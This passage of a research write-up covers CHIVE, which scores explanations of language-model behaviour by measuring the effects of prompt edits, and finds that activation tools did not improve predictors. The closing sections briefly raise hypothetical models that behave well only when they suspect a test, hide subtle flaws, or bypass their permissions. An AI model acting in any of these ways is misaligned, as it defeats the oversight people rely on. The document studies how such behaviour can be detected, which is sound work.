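| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | False |

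Opus concluded that Gemma's own arithmetic is overridden by parameter names that sound like bounds, and the renaming experiments support this well. But its report also lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs to stay helpful, even though asking Gemma to point out bugs halved the error rate. The researchers expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they score predictions only against the measured changes.

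### Three tools and no improvement

The main predictor is Claude Opus 4.8. It reads the transcript, the behaviour and its original rate, and a description of the edit, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. In three other conditions, it can also call an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Each call to the oracle includes a question about the activations from a chosen part of the transcript. The other two tools return descriptions of the activations at up to 32 token positions per call. The predictor can't edit the prompt or the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment.

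The scores below are AUROCs for Gemma's 1,294 claims. They measure how well true claims are ranked above false ones, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC of Dingeto's probes.

| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
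| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. For Opus, the 95% interval for every difference from the transcript-only score included zero. With 682 true and 612 false claims, an AUROC near 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.012, and the standard error of a paired difference should be smaller. The experiment could easily miss a gain of 0.01, but probably not a gain of 0.03 or 0.04.

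The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, for all 4,433 unfiltered Gemma claims, and for a version of Qwen3-8B that wrote out its reasoning before answering. With that reasoning in the transcript, the transcript-only predictor's score rose to 0.87. When the researchers kept only the 933 claims on which this predictor had been unsure, its score fell to 0.78, but the tools still didn't help.

### Why the tools may not have helped

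Much of what the tools reported was already in the transcript. For a subset of 952 claims, a judge looked for NLA outputs that supported each claim, without knowing whether the claim was true. It found supporting outputs for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. These outputs alone predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor. Combining the two improved on the transcript-only predictor by only 0.001.

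Limited coverage of the transcript doesn't seem to be the problem. Opus did no better with ten calls than with two, or with 64 positions per call than with 16. On transcripts of under 800 tokens, the researchers gave it the NLA's explanation for every token, and that didn't help either. None of these tests varied the layer, so the tools may still have read the wrong one.

The activations from one run may not show how a model would respond to a different prompt. Suppose two loan models read an application from someone with missed payments and a low income. The first model refuses only if both are present, and the second refuses if either is. On this application, the activations of both models could represent the missed payments, the low income and the refusal. Deleting the missed payments would change the first model's answer but not the second's. The difference between their rules is in the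 weights, and it affects the output only when the models read a different application.

The NLA outputs fit this account. Only three of 479 true claims had NLA outputs explicitly stating that the edited factor caused the behaviour, and checking every token instead of the ones Opus had selected raised the share only from 0.6% to 1.2%. But a causal statement may not improve the reconstruction, so the activations could contain causal information that is missing from the NLA's outputs. The researchers leave both possibilities open and suggest training the tools on CHIVE data. A text-only model with the same training would be the right baseline for that experiment.

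Activations can be more useful for predicting how a model will respond to the prompt it has just read. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an activation oracle correctly answered 71% of 489 multiple-choice questions about responses that Qwen3.6-27B hadn't written yet. GLM-5.3, an outside model that saw only the prompt, correctly answered 48%. Besides its access to activations, the oracle had the advantage of having been trained to predict behaviour.

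The predictor may also have used the tools badly. Gemini clearly did, since it could have kept its score of 0.793 by ignoring them. Opus did adjust its predictions based on what it read, with mixed results. In one case from an earlier run, Gemma wrongly explained some decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the edit removed the surrounding signs that the code came from a decompiler. The NLA's explanations mentioned preventing optimisation throughout and never mentioned decompilers, so Opus correctly raised its probability that Gemma would give the same answer after the edit.

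In another case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA repeatedly described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default setting would make no difference.

Access to the NLA changed Opus's yes-or-no prediction on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. A general shift towards "no effect" wouldn't by itself lower the AUROC, which depends only on ranking, so the NLA must also have failed to improve the ranking. The researchers rewrote the instructions by hand and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising them, but neither attempt helped. Poor instructions are therefore a less likely explanation, though there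 may still be a better way to use the tools.

The tools had helped in earlier tests on fine-tuned models such as the Taboo models, whose secret word stands out because it isn't in the prompt. In most CHIVE cases, the cause is something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, and a tool that mentions the cause doesn't distinguish it from the rest of the prompt.

*Pando* (2026) suggests that the type of tool also matters. It fine-tuned language models to follow known decision trees and controlled whether the models' explanations were faithful, misleading or absent. Black-box prompting did at least as well as every internal method when the explanations were faithful, but gradient-based methods helped when explanations were misleading or absent. A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change, so it is closer to the effect of an edit than a description of an activation is. CHIVE's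 comparison did not include a gradient-based method.

### Training models to predict the effects of edits

The researchers also used CHIVE's claims as training data. The explained model responds to a prompt, then reads a claim about an edit to the prompt and answers "Yes" or "No". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims from Opus's investigations, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368 claims from its investigations of itself. The larger model's improvement therefore can't come from a more capable investigator.

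To test whether the skill carried over, the researchers used questions with hints, like those in Li and colleagues' experiments. The training data hadn't targeted such questions. In one test the hint is a user's opinion about who is in the wrong in a Reddit post, and in the other it is a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. In each test, removing the hint changes the model's answer in 150 cases and makes little difference in another 150. The table gives approximate accuracies calculated from the published true- and false-positive rates, with standard errors of up to 3 points.

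| Explained model | Hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Suggested answer | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Suggested answer | 59% | 72% | 80% |

After training, both models did better on both tests, but only Qwen3-8B overtook Opus, and only on opinions. Qwen3.5-397B still recognised only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer. Opus has an advantage on the multiple-choice questions because answers that don't depend on the hint are more often correct, and Opus can often tell which answer is correct.

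The training also helped on new CHIVE claims, including some from PETRI, an automated tool that puts models into difficult multi-turn scenarios. On the filtered WildChat claims, Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.001 below Opus's (95% interval for the difference −0.021 to 0.020), and Qwen3.5-397B's was 0.013 above it (−0.009 to 0.035). On the unfiltered claims, the trained models were ahead by 0.015 (0.002 to 0.027) and 0.033 (0.021 to 0.044). At least on the unfiltered claims, then, outcomes can be predicted better than Opus predicted them from transcripts alone, and the activation tools hadn't helped Opus make those better predictions.

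This improvement doesn't seem to require privileged access, since an outside model trained on the same 23,944 claims did just as well. The researchers suggest that both models may still have been learning general facts about how the explained model behaves, and that self-explanation might have an advantage with more data. In another run, they added a penalty that kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged during training. This made the training labels a more accurate description of the model, but its predictions didn't improve.

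By contrast, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a large advantage for self-explanation. Its researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, using CHIVE's method for some of the later training data. The observer's mean AUROC was 0.907 across five tests, including one on whether the answer would change if the user hadn't stated an opinion. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

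Those low scores may not be due to a lack of access. An outside monitor without this training scored 0.828 from the transcripts alone, so the two trained models were poor at the task for some other reason as well. Before any training, Qwen scored 0.776 when the researchers asked it about its behaviour, which was higher than either outside model scored after training. CHIVE data can't explain much of the observer's success either, since training without it had already produced a score of 0.904.

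Training models to write open-ended explanations was less successful. When asked why it had given an answer, Qwen3.5-397B said whether the hint was responsible with 68% accuracy after training, up from 59% before. Qwen3-8B didn't improve. On CHIVE claims, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made specific and often incorrect claims about edits. Mayne and colleagues had found that self-explanations helped predictors, but their questions had two possible answers and mostly used structured data. Explaining an odd response to a long prompt is probably harder.

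### What prompt edits can and can't test

Measuring how a prompt edit changes a model's behaviour tests an explanation regardless of how plausible it sounds. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. In its reasoning, the model justified choosing *Phineas and Ferb* by saying that the show was a big hit. It chose the show in all 30 responses when the show was first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when the researchers moved it to the end. A judge relying on general knowledge would probably have accepted the stated reason.

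However, the label can be wrong about whether a model used something when several causes are each enough to produce the same output. If the missed payments and the collection agency would each lead to a refusal, deleting either one alone has no effect, so both claims count as false. Deleting both would reveal the dependence, but CHIVE's filters remove edits that change several things at once. The filters and thresholds also exclude rare behaviours and moderate effects, so the scores apply to causes that are unusually easy to isolate.

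Anyone who can query the model could run the edit, so the researchers defend the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the paper's summary, co-author Samuel Marks calls the test fair and says it lowered his opinion of the tools. He adds that the way the test is built favours methods based on inputs and outputs, since every cause in it is something an experimenter can edit in the prompt.

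Marks expects internal tools to be more useful where such edits are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects a test, and it is hard to write a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone. A model might also know that its answer contains a flaw too subtle for people to notice. If a model suspects a test but would have behaved the same way without the suspicion, removing the suspicion won't change its behaviour, so the counterfactual target can't reveal the suspicion.

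CHIVE also starts from a proposed cause, so it doesn't measure whether a tool can suggest a cause nobody had considered. The researchers doubt that this is a large omission. They described the behaviour in four published NLA case studies, including the English prompts that received Russian replies, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause. For every case, the cause the NLA had helped to find was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers wrote the descriptions after learning the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

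Many claims about beliefs depend on a counterfactual too. Anthropic's summary of *Would this change your answer?* gives the example of a claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. The claim is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them without that belief, which an activation reading alone doesn't establish. The summary recommends treating such causal claims as suggestive until an intervention confirms them. It also notes that most of the case studies in Anthropic's published safety reports don't include the conclusions of someone who read only the transcript, so it is hard to know how much the internal tools added.
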